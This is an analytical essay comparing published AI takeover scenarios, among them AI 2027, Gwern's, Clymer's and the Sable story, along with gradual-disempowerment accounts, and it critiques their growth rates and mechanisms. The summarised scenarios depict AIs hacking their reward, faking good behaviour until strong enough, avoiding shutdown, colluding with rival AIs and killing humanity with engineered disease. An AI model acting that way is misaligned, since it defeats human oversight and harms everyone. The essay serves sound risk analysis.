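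The story gives much weaker support for the step from computing power to ability. Gwern's rule of thumb is that ten times as much search is worth about 200 Elo points, so a thousandfold increase would be worth 600. That would give the new version a 97% chance of beating the old one at a game. For the successor, the story instead takes the natural logarithm of 1,000, calls the result about "7× smarter", and has the AI match or beat the best people at nearly everything. Both figures compare the AI with its earlier self, and neither shows how it compares with people. Most of the growth also comes from seizing hardware, which the AI can do only once, so it is not much of a feedback loop. The AI also discovers a training method that compresses decades of training into days, but the story doesn't explain why such a method should exist.

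Clymer's scenario specifies a mechanism for the self-improvement loop, its speed and its limit. An AI called U3 starts out equivalent to a top researcher working at ten times human speed, and its company runs the equivalent of a thousand such researchers. Within a few weeks U3 is working at 20 times human speed, and a few weeks after that at 100 times. It uses many copies that use little compute to look for its own weaknesses, and a few powerful ones to produce training material that corrects them. At about 1,000 times human speed, further improvements become hard to find. Clymer doesn't say where any of these numbers come from, and the mechanism doesn't explain why the limit is 1,000 rather than 50.

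### The rates in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as it develops a series of AI systems, Agent-1 to Agent-5. Its main measure is the "AI R&D progress multiplier", which is how many weeks of algorithmic progress without AI equal one week with it. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 10 in June, 25 in August and 50 in September. The multiplier excludes growth in computing power, so a value of 10 makes overall progress only about five times as fast.

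A multiplier is a relative speed, and Kokotajlo and colleagues note that it does not remove limits. If human researchers would have reached a physical limit after ten years, AIs with a multiplier of 100 would reach the same limit after about five weeks.

Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that many readers missed the research supplements, which he thinks turn a "cool story" into a contribution to the debate. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the most relevant supplement here, assumes that a "superhuman coder" arrives in March 2027 and estimates how long superintelligence would take from there with no increase in the computing power used for training.

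| Milestone | Multiplier | Median date (80% range) | Date in the story | Time to the next milestone if only people did the research (80% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: matches the best human coder in AI research, faster and cheaply | 5 | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 | 15% chance of none, otherwise 4 years (1.5–10) |
| Superhuman AI researcher: the same for all AI research | 25 | July 2027 (March 2027–March 2028) | August 2027 | 19 years (2.3–380) |
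| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human researcher | 250 | November 2027 (May 2027–2034) | November 2027 | 95 years (2.4–1,000,000) |
| Superintelligence: vastly better than the best human at every intellectual task | 2,000 | April 2028 (June 2027–after 2100) | December 2027 | – |

At the medians, well over a century of human research fits into about thirteen months. The calculation behind this is simple enough to check. Let H be the years that people would need to get from one milestone to the next, and let the multiplier rise smoothly from m₁ to m₂ as the work proceeds. The time in years is then

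T = (H / m₁) × (1 − m₁/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁).

For the step from the superhuman to the superintelligent researcher, H is 19 years and the multiplier rises from 25 (m₁) to 250 (m₂). If the multiplier stayed at 25, the work would take 19/25 of a year, or about nine months. With the tenfold rise, it takes 0.3 years, or under four months, which matches the supplement's median. The next step takes 0.16 years, or about two months, which also matches the published figure.

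*AI 2027* gives a mechanism with rates. It also allows for diminishing returns, since each step would take people about five times as long as the last. Progress still accelerates because the multiplier grows at least as fast as the difficulty. This conclusion depends on the values of H and m, which are based on very little data.

### Where the numbers come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland chose the multiplier of 5 by judgement. They suppose that coding becomes about a hundred times faster, then ask how much this helps when researchers still have to choose experiments and wait for them to run. They guess a range for each benefit, such as 1.2 to 2 for wasting less computing power, and multiply the ranges to get 5.8. They settle on 5, which they call "just a guess".

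They estimate the multiplier of 25 in three ways. Multiplying guessed benefits again gives 417, which they set aside because it "feels too high". The other two methods rely on small surveys:

- One method starts from what would happen if every researcher worked 30 times as fast with the same chips. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that a tenth of the computing power would leave them working at 60% of their usual speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lower this to 40% for frontier researchers and extrapolate it to a thirtieth of the computing power, which gives 22% and an overall speed-up of 7. (Their formula actually gives 26%, and a speed-up of nearly 8.) They multiply by 3 for having more researchers and by 2.5 for having only excellent ones, then reduce the total because copies share blind spots. The result is 26.
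- The other method uses interviews with five current or former employees of frontier AI companies. The interviewer asked how much faster progress would be with 30 AI copies of each colleague, all working 30 times as fast. The answers ran from 1.5 to 20, with an average of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland double this to count software alone and multiply by 2.5 for excellence, which gives 24.

They were surprised that the two results were so close, but both contain the same factor of 2.5, which comes from a survey of eight friends who work or used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The friends' median answer was that a company staffed entirely by its best researchers would progress 6.25 times as fast as one staffed by its average ones, and 2.5 is the square root of that.

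The increase from 25 to 250 also relies on estimates from the same eight people. They estimated that the best researchers have a 3.25-fold advantage in choosing experiments, apart from their skill at engineering. The superintelligent researcher is defined as being twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the average one at the company, so its advantage is 3.25 squared, or roughly 10, and ten times 25 is 250. The last multiplier, 2,000, is eight times that, and Kokotajlo and Lifland reached it by reducing a larger figure by judgement. The method assumes that a scale based on differences between colleagues continues beyond human ability.

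They defend that assumption by arguing that skill at choosing experiments has no visible ceiling among people, so it would be odd if the best human happened to be at the limit. This makes some room for improvement beyond the best human likely, but it doesn't make their estimate of a thousandfold gain from better choice of experiments likely. They describe one of their own arguments about the ceiling as "hand-wavy".

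Kokotajlo and Lifland also cite better choice of experiments in answer to the objection that waiting for experiments limits how fast research can go. They argue that an AI could choose experiments that are ten times as informative and so need a tenth as many. This reply is sound in principle, but it makes the forecast depend even more heavily on the headroom.

The other inputs, the times people would need for each step, matter at least as much. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the world will have put in ten years' worth of research, at 2025 rates, by the time AI matches an average OpenBrain researcher, and that people would need five more years to reach a superhuman researcher. Their formula for diminishing returns then implies that people would need 19 years for the next step. If the five years were ten, the next step would take people 60. With the same multipliers, that change raises the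 time from superhuman researcher to superintelligence from about five months to nearly two years. Their 80% range for the five-year estimate runs from one year to 25.

The choice of five years also implies that r, the returns to research, is about 4, while the central estimates from past data run from 0.83 to 1.89. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that such data understate r because they measure the fall in resources needed to reach an old level of ability. Old methods might never reach the new level with any amount of resources, just as Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years and still lose to the best programs. Tadepalli's later estimate of 3.45 for returns in capability somewhat supports this. However, nobody has measured the effect directly, and their argument supports a higher r but not 4 specifically.

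Kokotajlo and Lifland published their code, survey answers and doubts, and in December 2025 added a note that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". They also asked professional forecasters, who expected the step to a superintelligent researcher to take about a year, three times as long as Kokotajlo and Lifland's own median estimate.

### titotal's critique and the corrections

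*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) is the best-known attack on the modelling. It concerns a different supplement, which forecasts when the superhuman coder arrives. That forecast starts from the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, which had been doubling every seven months up to 2024 and about every four months since.

According to *The practical value of flawed models*, a friendly reply, much of the critique is about the assumption that doublings in task length get faster. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each one after that takes a tenth less time than the last. All future doublings then fit into 40 months. Because the model reaches tasks of any length by that date, its forecast depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve and hardly at all on how good AI is today or how long the tasks have to be. The writer of the reply had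 also distrusted the assumption and had set its probability to nearly zero when running the code.

Lifland checked titotal's article for factual errors before it appeared, and the AI 2027 project has corrected its work several times. Its *Timelines Forecast* records an update in May 2025 that made the dates somewhat later and another in July that made the median a year and a half later. titotal thought the revised model was better but that most of the objections still applied. In December the project replaced a published graph after finding a mistake in how it had produced the curve, and at the end of the month it replaced the whole model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than before, largely because it assumed less help from AI before that point. The forecasters have since brought their dates forward again because of METR's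 findings at Anthropic.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, welcomed the substance of titotal's critique but objected to the word "bad" in its title. If the critique is right, it changes when the explosion starts but not its speed, because the takeoff supplement takes the starting date as given. The speed estimate has a separate weakness, which is that it relies on surveys and guesses.

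### Why Sable waits

Sable begins with more advantages than the AIs in most of these stories. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes passages from the book in which Sable has a long-term memory, reasons in strings of numbers instead of words, and performs better the more machines it runs on. A company called Galvanic runs it on mathematics problems for sixteen hours, using 200,000 chips. If each of its thoughts were worth one English word, a person would need 14,000 years to think them all. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, then a major open problem in mathematics, but chooses not to because the proof would attract attention.

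AI in Context, which retold the story in a video, removed several of these advantages to make Sable more like existing models. It argues that a dangerous scenario may not need any new design breakthrough. In the book, some of Sable's strength comes from breakthroughs that Yudkowsky and Soares invented for the story.

Despite that start, Sable does not make itself superintelligent at once. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, it holds back because it has an alignment problem of its own. A much smarter successor might not want what Sable wants. Sable influences its own training and builds versions that are cleverer in one narrow field, such as medicine, but crippled so that they follow orders. Through the middle of the story, it does not create a general mind greater than its own. Goal preservation predicts this limit on self-improvement, and Sable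 is the only one of the five AIs whose plot is slowed by it.

The story still depends on a leap to superintelligence, which comes in Chapter 9. In *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, another page of the online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they chose "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario". They call it "entirely plausible" that Sable would have reached superintelligence easily if Galvanic had told it to improve itself as much as possible. The story could then have gone straight from the opening of Chapter 7 to Chapter 9, skipping the long middle chapter.

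They support the leap with examples of sudden change, including the news of the atomic bomb in August 1945 and the arrival of ChatGPT. The bomb surprised the public, but it came after years of secret work by an enormous industrial project, so it is evidence that a breakthrough can look sudden from outside, not that it can happen quickly. They don't offer a rate for Sable's leap, and these examples can't provide one.

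In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the question *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?* Their best guess is that a threshold lies between present AIs and ones that can develop their own technologies, like the gap between chimpanzees and humans. They compare it to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron produces 0.98 more and explodes if each produces 1.02. The comparison describes a threshold well, and it resembles the difference between r just below 1 and r just above it. But it isn't evidence of where the threshold for AI is, or of how long the first AI to cross it would stay alone. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a story with several AIs would also have been harder to write, and that they don't think rivals would change the ending much.

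Others have complained that Sable's dangerous abilities arrive too suddenly, given how gradual AI progress has been. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* answers that steady growth in intelligence can still suddenly change what an AI can do, such as enabling it to outwit everyone trying to stop it. This is correct, so gradual progress does not guarantee a warning. But the argument does not defend the speed of the later leap to superintelligence.

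### What the AIs want

Bostrom leaves the AI's motive out of the sequence and discusses it in the next chapter. Gwern's AI wants reward, the score that its training has taught it to maximise. It reads a story about a rogue AI, calculates that it would get the most reward by seizing the computers that set its score, and concludes that it must also protect them for ever. It knows that its makers intended something else and doesn't care. The aim is clear, but late in the story the AI trains a far larger successor from scratch, and Gwern doesn't address whether the successor will pursue the same reward.

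In Clymer's story, training first turns U3 from a helpful character into one that seeks reward. Its values then keep changing as it reflects on them in reasoning that people can't read. These values carry over from version to version because U3's makers transplant its memories. This explains how a bad aim could arise and last, but the reader never learns what the aim is, and the survivors don't know either at the end.

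Kokotajlo and colleagues give a more specific scenario, in which training rewards Agent-4 for succeeding at tasks but can check its honesty only in narrow areas. As a result, Agent-4 wants to continue AI research, grow in knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. It cares about people's wishes roughly as much as most people care about the wishes of insects. It faces the same problem as Sable but solves it within about two months. Some 300,000 copies, working at 60 times human speed, come to understand their own workings well enough to design Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4.

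At that speed, each copy does ten years of thinking in two months, and Kokotajlo and colleagues argue plausibly that this kind of research needs more thought than computing power. Their only evidence that ten years would be enough is their statement that Agent-4 has "resources sufficient to the task". In the scenario, the same research also makes Agent-5 much more intelligent, which the plot also requires.

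### From control to killing

The five stories have very different timetables. In Gwern's, the AI first becomes aware of itself and, less than a week later, has a successor that outdoes people at most things. The world is lost within a month. The later headings "1 Year", "1 Decade" and "1 Century" have no text under them. Gwern covers the killing in about a paragraph on microscopic machines that copy themselves, plus a hint of nuclear war, but doesn't explain how the AI would build the machines or how long that would take.

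Clymer spends about a third of the story on the takeover. U3 uses human workers to develop an engineered disease, provokes a war between the United States and China to weaken both, and then releases the disease. (The story's dates are inconsistent, since the war begins in July 2026 and the outbreak two weeks later is in June.) Clymer names waiting for experiments as U3's biggest bottleneck, but U3 avoids much of the waiting by running simulations. It finishes in about four months what human scientists had expected to take at least a decade. By January 2027, 3% of humanity is alive. U3 keeps the survivors, first because it needs workers and later because keeping them takes so few resources that "a grain of morality" is reason enough. By 2031 robots outnumber human workers, and people live on under glass domes. The story therefore depicts mass death followed by permanent disempowerment, not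 extinction. A commenter on the story doubted that so few people could keep the necessary industry going.

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, AI takes control well before it kills people. Overseers at the AI company OpenBrain vote six to four to keep using its AI, Agent-4, despite signs that it is working against them, because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027, the last month in which people have a plausible chance of keeping control. Governments and investors give the AI power because they find its advice excellent and want the factories it offers. In 2028 it makes a secret bargain with its Chinese counterpart, and a public treaty in 2029 replaces both with a joint successor. By the middle of 2030 the successor's robots can operate without people, and the successor kills humans with engineered disease and drones.

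Most of the text is about the years before everybody dies, and the passage in which they die is only about 90 words long. Kaveh complained of this imbalance. One sentence covers the survivors, who are in bunkers and submarines until drones find them. The AI stores scans of the victims' brains, possibly to revive them, so even in this scenario the loss may not be quite complete from the AI's point of view.

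In the Sable story, an engineered disease strikes in several waves while the AI is still expanding, and people remain to run the power stations. Humanity dies out after the AI's leap in intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* that Chapter 9, unlike the chapters before it, is meant to give "a sense of scope" and of what is at stake. In Bostrom's scenario, which covers the deaths in a few sentences, the AI might begin with a strike against humanity or, if nobody could threaten it, build over the places where people live.

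### The scenarios against the seven questions

In this table, "stated with a mechanism" means that the scenario includes a cause that a reader could examine and dispute, whether or not that cause would work. Two of the seven questions have two parts, so they take up two rows each. The column for Bostrom covers only the sequence, not the rest of the book.

| Question | Bostrom | Gwern | Clymer | *AI 2027* | Sable |
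|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Which system, with what access? | asserted | stated with a mechanism | stated with a mechanism | stated with a mechanism | stated with a mechanism |
| 2. How fast does ability grow, and what limits it? | asserted | stated with a mechanism | stated with a mechanism | stated with a mechanism | asserted |
| 3a. What does it aim at? | absent | stated with a mechanism | asserted | stated with a mechanism | asserted |
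| 3b. Does the aim survive redesign? | absent | absent | stated with a mechanism | stated with a mechanism | stated with a mechanism |
| 4. Why does the aim lead to deaths? | stated with a mechanism | stated with a mechanism | stated with a mechanism | stated with a mechanism | stated with a mechanism |
| 5. How does ability become control? | asserted | asserted | stated with a mechanism | stated with a mechanism | stated with a mechanism |
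| 6. Why do detection, rivals and resistance fail? | asserted | stated with a mechanism | stated with a mechanism | stated with a mechanism | asserted |
| 7a. Why does nobody survive? | asserted | asserted | absent (people survive) | asserted | asserted |
| 7b. What keeps the machines running? | asserted | asserted | stated with a mechanism | stated with a mechanism | stated with a mechanism |

The fourth row is weaker than it looks. All five writers give a reason why an AI might kill people, usually that people are a threat or in the way, but only Clymer considers whether sparing a few would take much of the AI's resources, and in that story the AI does spare them. The row on survivors is the weakest, and no scenario in the table explains both how growth would become explosive and how the last person would die.

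Bostrom asserts two steps in his four-stage scenario without arguing for them. In the second stage, the intelligence explosion happens because the AI has become better than people at designing AI. Later, the AI makes a secret plan, and Bostrom stipulates that it won't be one that people today could tell would fail. This is reasonable to expect of a superintelligence, but it means that no objection to a particular plan can count against the scenario.

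The turning point in Gwern's story comes when a thousandfold increase in computing produces a mind that surpasses people. Gwern quantifies everything before that point but almost nothing after it.

Halfway through, Clymer interrupts the story to admit to being a 22-year-old programmer with no training in biology since high school, trying to write a weapons programme for a "godlike superintelligence". Clymer was tempted to end the story there and take humanity's defeat for granted, but rejected that as a "superintelligence of the gaps". The second half includes many events and dates, but Clymer says the guesses in it are "probably wildly off".

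Kokotajlo and colleagues say that their forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, and that from October 2027 they are guessing at the strategy of something cleverer than themselves. They also give fewer numbers once the story moves from software to factories. At the end of 2028 the AI-run industrial zones are making a million robots a month. Economic growth in the story speeds up about thirtyfold, which would shorten the economy's doubling time from twenty years to eight months. At that rate the world would have about 55 million robots by the middle of 2030, or one for every 150 people. Yet by the start of that year the robot economy has already filled its zones and large parts of the ocean, and can expand only into the places where people live. Growth in 2029 must therefore have been far faster. Kokotajlo and colleagues discuss possible doubling times of a year,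 a few weeks and half a day, but don't say which the story uses.

The reason for the killing is just as brief. The AI finds people "too much of an impediment", although it has captured their governments and has little trouble getting permission to build wherever it likes.

Yudkowsky and Soares assert Sable's leap in intelligence without explaining it. They give a careful reason why Sable doesn't make the leap earlier, but that reason makes the later leap harder to explain, because by Chapter 9 Sable must either have solved the problem that held it back or have decided to take the risk. The scenario also leaves open how long the leap lasts and what would limit it, the same questions that the phrase "recursive self-improvement" leaves open.

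## Published scenarios without an intelligence explosion

Several well-known accounts of AI catastrophe don't rely on the leap in intelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares leave unexplained in the Sable story. In one, AIs no smarter than people win because there are so many of them. In others, people hand over control gradually. These accounts avoid the step that is hardest to justify. But in stories with an intelligence explosion, that step also explains why the takeover is fast and why nobody can resist it, so accounts without it need another explanation for both.

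### Numbers instead of superhuman ability

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* in 2022. He supposes that around 2036 a company trains an AI that can do anything a person could do working remotely from a computer. Training takes far more computing than running, so the company can then use the same computing power to run a huge number of copies. If training takes C operations in total and each copy needs c operations a second, the number of copies that could run for a year is

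N = C / (c × 31.5 million seconds).

Drawing on a report by Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky sets C at 10³⁰ and c at 10¹⁴, which gives about 300 million copies. That is more than a hundred times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more chips until there were billions of them.

The result depends heavily on c. Cotra's central estimate of c was ten times higher, which would cut the number of copies to 30 million. Karnofsky also notes that a later date would increase the number, so an AI that arrives well before 2036, as many forecasters now expect, would probably start with fewer copies.

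In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated that OpenAI's existing chips could run about 7 million "digital workers" on tasks that AI could already do, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Growing 43-fold, from 7 million to 300 million, would take about two years if each year the number of chips doubles and software efficiency triples, as it has recently.

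However, newer models get much of their ability from reasoning at length each time someone uses them. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that if this takes 100 times as much computing, a company can run only 1% as many copies. The two years then become nearly five. The first human-level AIs might cost more than the people they replace, which would delay Karnofsky's next step, using the copies' earnings to buy more chips.

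Large numbers of AIs could also cause an intelligence explosion in this scenario. Epoch AI puts the combined staff of the frontier AI companies at roughly 10,000, so 7 million digital workers able to do AI research would outnumber them 700 to one. Karnofsky expects the AIs to look for ways to run more copies on the same chips. His scenario therefore avoids an intelligence explosion only if diminishing returns or a shortage of chips for experiments slow the research enough.

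Karnofsky answers the second of the seven questions, how fast capability grows, with a calculation that anyone can check. The first duration doesn't apply, because his scenario doesn't require superintelligence. The second duration is probably longer, since human-level AIs would need time to gather resources, but he doesn't estimate it. On the question of aims, he assumes that the AIs want to overthrow humanity "for some weird reason". By "defeat" he means that people are killed, enslaved or forcibly contained, so the argument doesn't try to establish extinction.

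### Bodies, rivals and warning signs

Karnofsky answers the objection that AIs have no bodies by saying that they could earn money, operate machines remotely and recruit human helpers. He thinks people would be right to fear a vast, skilled and hostile human population on another planet, even if it could reach Earth only through the internet. He accepts that the AIs would be handicapped by starting out on machines that humans can switch off, and he expects them to look for a base that is safe from shutdown. Keeping the number of AIs small wouldn't remove the danger, in his view, because an AI that escaped would find plenty of computing power to rent.

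Another objection is that rival AIs would keep one another in check. At least five companies now have large amounts of computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Karnofsky answers that a balance of power among AIs doesn't help if their goals all differ from humans' and they are willing to work together. A commenter asked why they would be willing, since even a small difference in goals might set two powerful AIs against each other. Karnofsky said the question was outside the scope of the post, but thought cooperation was reasonably likely among AIs that companies had built by very similar methods. The whole argument depends on the AIs cooperating, because otherwise the 300 million AIs would not be a single force.

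Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but compares the AIs to a population before a civil war, which stays mostly quiet until it sees a chance to win. The same commenter replied that people, too, would start fighting quickly once they saw a takeover coming, since almost everyone would lose by it. That is a good reply if the warnings are clear and come early, but not if the AIs behave well until they are strong enough to win.

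### Getting what we measure

*What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes in the first of its two parts what happens when AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure. It is easier to train an AI to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, because reports can be counted. As AIs make more of society's decisions, the measured results keep improving but match what people wanted less and less. An automated police force, for example, might suppress complaints. Countries that try to slow down fall behind economically and militarily. People gradually lose their influence, perhaps without any moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

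The second part concerns AIs that seek influence, which would do well in training because that is how they gain influence. Testing for good behaviour might only favour the AIs that are best at appearing well behaved. The AIs make themselves useful for years. Then a shock, such as a war or a natural disaster, leaves people unable to recover if many automated systems fail together. At that point the AIs stop cooperating, because they gain more by seizing control.

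Christiano accounts for an AI's aims better than most intelligence-explosion stories do, because he explains how ordinary training could favour a dangerous aim without having to specify the AI's ultimate goal. He also argues that resistance might fail because people who are good at stopping small failures may never see a medium-sized one that would alarm them. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he added that once people have delegated the world's work to AIs that are collectively much more powerful than they are, they can't reverse the decision, because the AIs could stop them. His later *Another (outer) alignment failure story* suggests that competence might not be enough either. In it, society handles AI better than he expects, but alignment is harder and the outcome is worse.

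The second duration grows to years in this account, but an intelligence explosion may still come later. The researcher Carl Shulman complained in the comments that readers were missing the end state, in which AIs control all the armies that matter. Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano (2019), agreed that he had understated this end state. He expected AI capable of catastrophe to arrive only shortly before the "singularity", and thought a robot takeover might come about a year after people lost control. He had focused on the earlier period because people could still have changed the outcome then.

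### Automating the economy first

The blogger Roko's *Stuxnet, not Skynet* is named after a computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment while technicians' screens showed nothing wrong. In the story, a company relies on an AI adviser it doesn't understand, and the adviser comes to control the leading AI laboratories. Rival countries, each afraid of falling behind, then adopt its robots for their economies and armies. People still think they are in charge because the AI controls the information they rely on.

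Roko argues that the hard part by this stage is automating the economy, not killing people. This scenario deals with the self-sufficiency problem better than most explosion stories do, and it gives people themselves a reason to build the robots. It also moves the delay into the second duration, which includes the whole period of automation, so the third can be very short.

Roko's story begins with a "vastly superhuman" system and deliberately leaves out how anyone built it, so it assumes the result of an intelligence explosion without describing one. Roko says the takeover could take days, months or years, with 20 years as one example, but it can't take days if the economy has to be automated first. Roko's comparison with chimpanzees doesn't support a fast or complete extinction either, because humans have killed about 80% of chimpanzees in a century, mostly without trying.

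### Deaths that nobody intends

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts scenarios by who, if anyone, intends to kill: no one, states, other institutions, individuals, or AI itself. "Omnicide" here means the killing of all or almost all humans, so some of the scenarios would fall short of extinction.

In the case where no one intends the deaths, humanoid robots become common from 2027. Some places grant them legal rights, and by 2030 they do most of the work, earn money and buy things. People become a small minority of both consumers and voters. Farmland then becomes more profitable under solar panels than under crops. The world abandons agriculture, and within a few years most of the remaining people starve or die from other side effects. Some die earlier when machines crush their protests, so the label "unintentional" does not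 quite fit every death.

This scenario explains unusually clearly why people die. The price of land is enough to kill them, even if no AI wants anyone dead or wants to control the world. The weak point is the schedule. The dates make the scenario fast, but it gives no growth rate to support them. Critch and Tsimerman suggest that robots might make up 2% of the human-shaped figures in big cities in the early stage. If that stage is 2027 and the number of robots doubles every year, the rate Damon Binder estimated for a fully automated economy, robots would make up only about 14% by 2030 and would take nearly six years to outnumber people.

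Most of their other cases have a long build-up and a quick end. In one, states automate their defences until a minor clash escalates into a war that nobody can stop. In another, an AI government keeps people content until its economy no longer needs them. The case about a conflict between robotics companies and governments does involve the feedback loop, because it assumes that AI companies have already automated most of their own research in 2025, which did not happen.

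### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how people could lose control even if no AI ever tries to take it. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions depend on them. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of GDP and consumer spending equals about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator's police can refuse an order. If AI does all this work better, institutions can prosper without keeping people satisfied. States that live on oil revenue already tend to depend less on their citizens and answer to them less.

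Fixing one of these systems can weaken another. If a government taxes AI companies and shares out the money, people keep their incomes but rely on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, where people stay rich but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, where they can't reliably get food or housing because machines outbid them for land and energy.

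*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests how this might begin on a small scale. Teams of people and AI could win business by being more efficient than people alone, even though their work would reflect human values less well.

The argument is strongest on how ability becomes control and why rivals don't prevent it, since rivalry pushes companies and governments to hand over decisions. It is much weaker on extinction, which Kulveit and colleagues say only "could plausibly" follow. They give no timetable of their own. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) predicts that people's economic role will become vestigial "within decades". In 2024 Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control in a way that led to extinction. He thought humanity would most likely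 cede control between 2030 and 2040, and that the last people would die between 2040 and 2050.

People who lose influence may later regain it. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to expect the loss to be permanent: automated security forces could stop protests before they threatened anyone in power. They don't estimate when this would become possible.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh gave this contrast its usual names, decisive and accumulative risk, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). Kasirzadeh calls a risk decisive if an abrupt, large-scale event causes the catastrophe, as when a superintelligence seizes power. A risk is accumulative if many smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Decisive risks start from one system whose effects reach everywhere, while accumulative risks start from many systems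 that each affect part of society and whose effects then compound.

Her example is set in 2040. By then, manipulation, mass surveillance and unemployment have worn away public trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An attack on power grids then sets off blackouts, a financial crash, unrest and wars. A healthier society might have coped with the attack. Resistance fails partly because the institutions that would organise it no longer work.

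Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without human extinction. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread of Covid-19 showed. This supports the claim that a collapse could be global, but not that it would be permanent or kill everyone. Global blackouts would also shut down many of the AIs, so survivors would face terrible conditions but not necessarily AIs working against them.

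### Long build-ups and sudden ends

One might expect scenarios without an explosion to explain more and move more slowly. Their timetables only partly fit.

| Account | Time to lose control | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | No figure | Defeat, with extinction left open |
| Christiano | Years of growing reliance, then a sudden break | Robot takeover in perhaps a year, with no figure for deaths |
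| Roko | Up to 20 years in one version | Sudden killing |
| Critch and Tsimerman, unintended deaths | About four years | Most people die within a few years |
| Critch's 2024 forecast | Most likely by 2030–2040 | Last deaths in 2040–2050 |
| Kulveit and colleagues | No figure | Extinction possible, with no date |
| Kasirzadeh | Build-up until 2040, then a sudden trigger | Collapse, with extinction left open |

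Gradual disempowerment fits the expectation best. Christiano's second part, Roko's story and Kasirzadeh's example are exceptions, because each ends abruptly after a long build-up.

Those three scenarios all end abruptly, but only Roko's ends with everyone dead, and it relies on a superhuman AI and an economy that people have already automated. A scenario without an intelligence explosion can therefore still end quickly and completely, but only after years of building the machines that make such an ending possible.

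Slower accounts also may not explain the mechanism much better. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, describe feedback that makes matters worse but none that makes them better. In their accounts, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, although new technologies have often provoked conflict. People act on what they expect, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Fear of AI could therefore produce political upheaval long before AI was capable of taking over.

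The criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss resistance and argue that those who hold back will lose to competitors who don't. But they give no rate for competition or resistance, so readers can't tell which would outpace the other. Resistance also matters more in a slow scenario, because one that takes 20 years has to explain why voters, unions, courts and armies fail to stop it in all that time. Jedlička expects some of the resulting conflicts to slow or reverse the spread of AI, though others could themselves cause sudden breaks.
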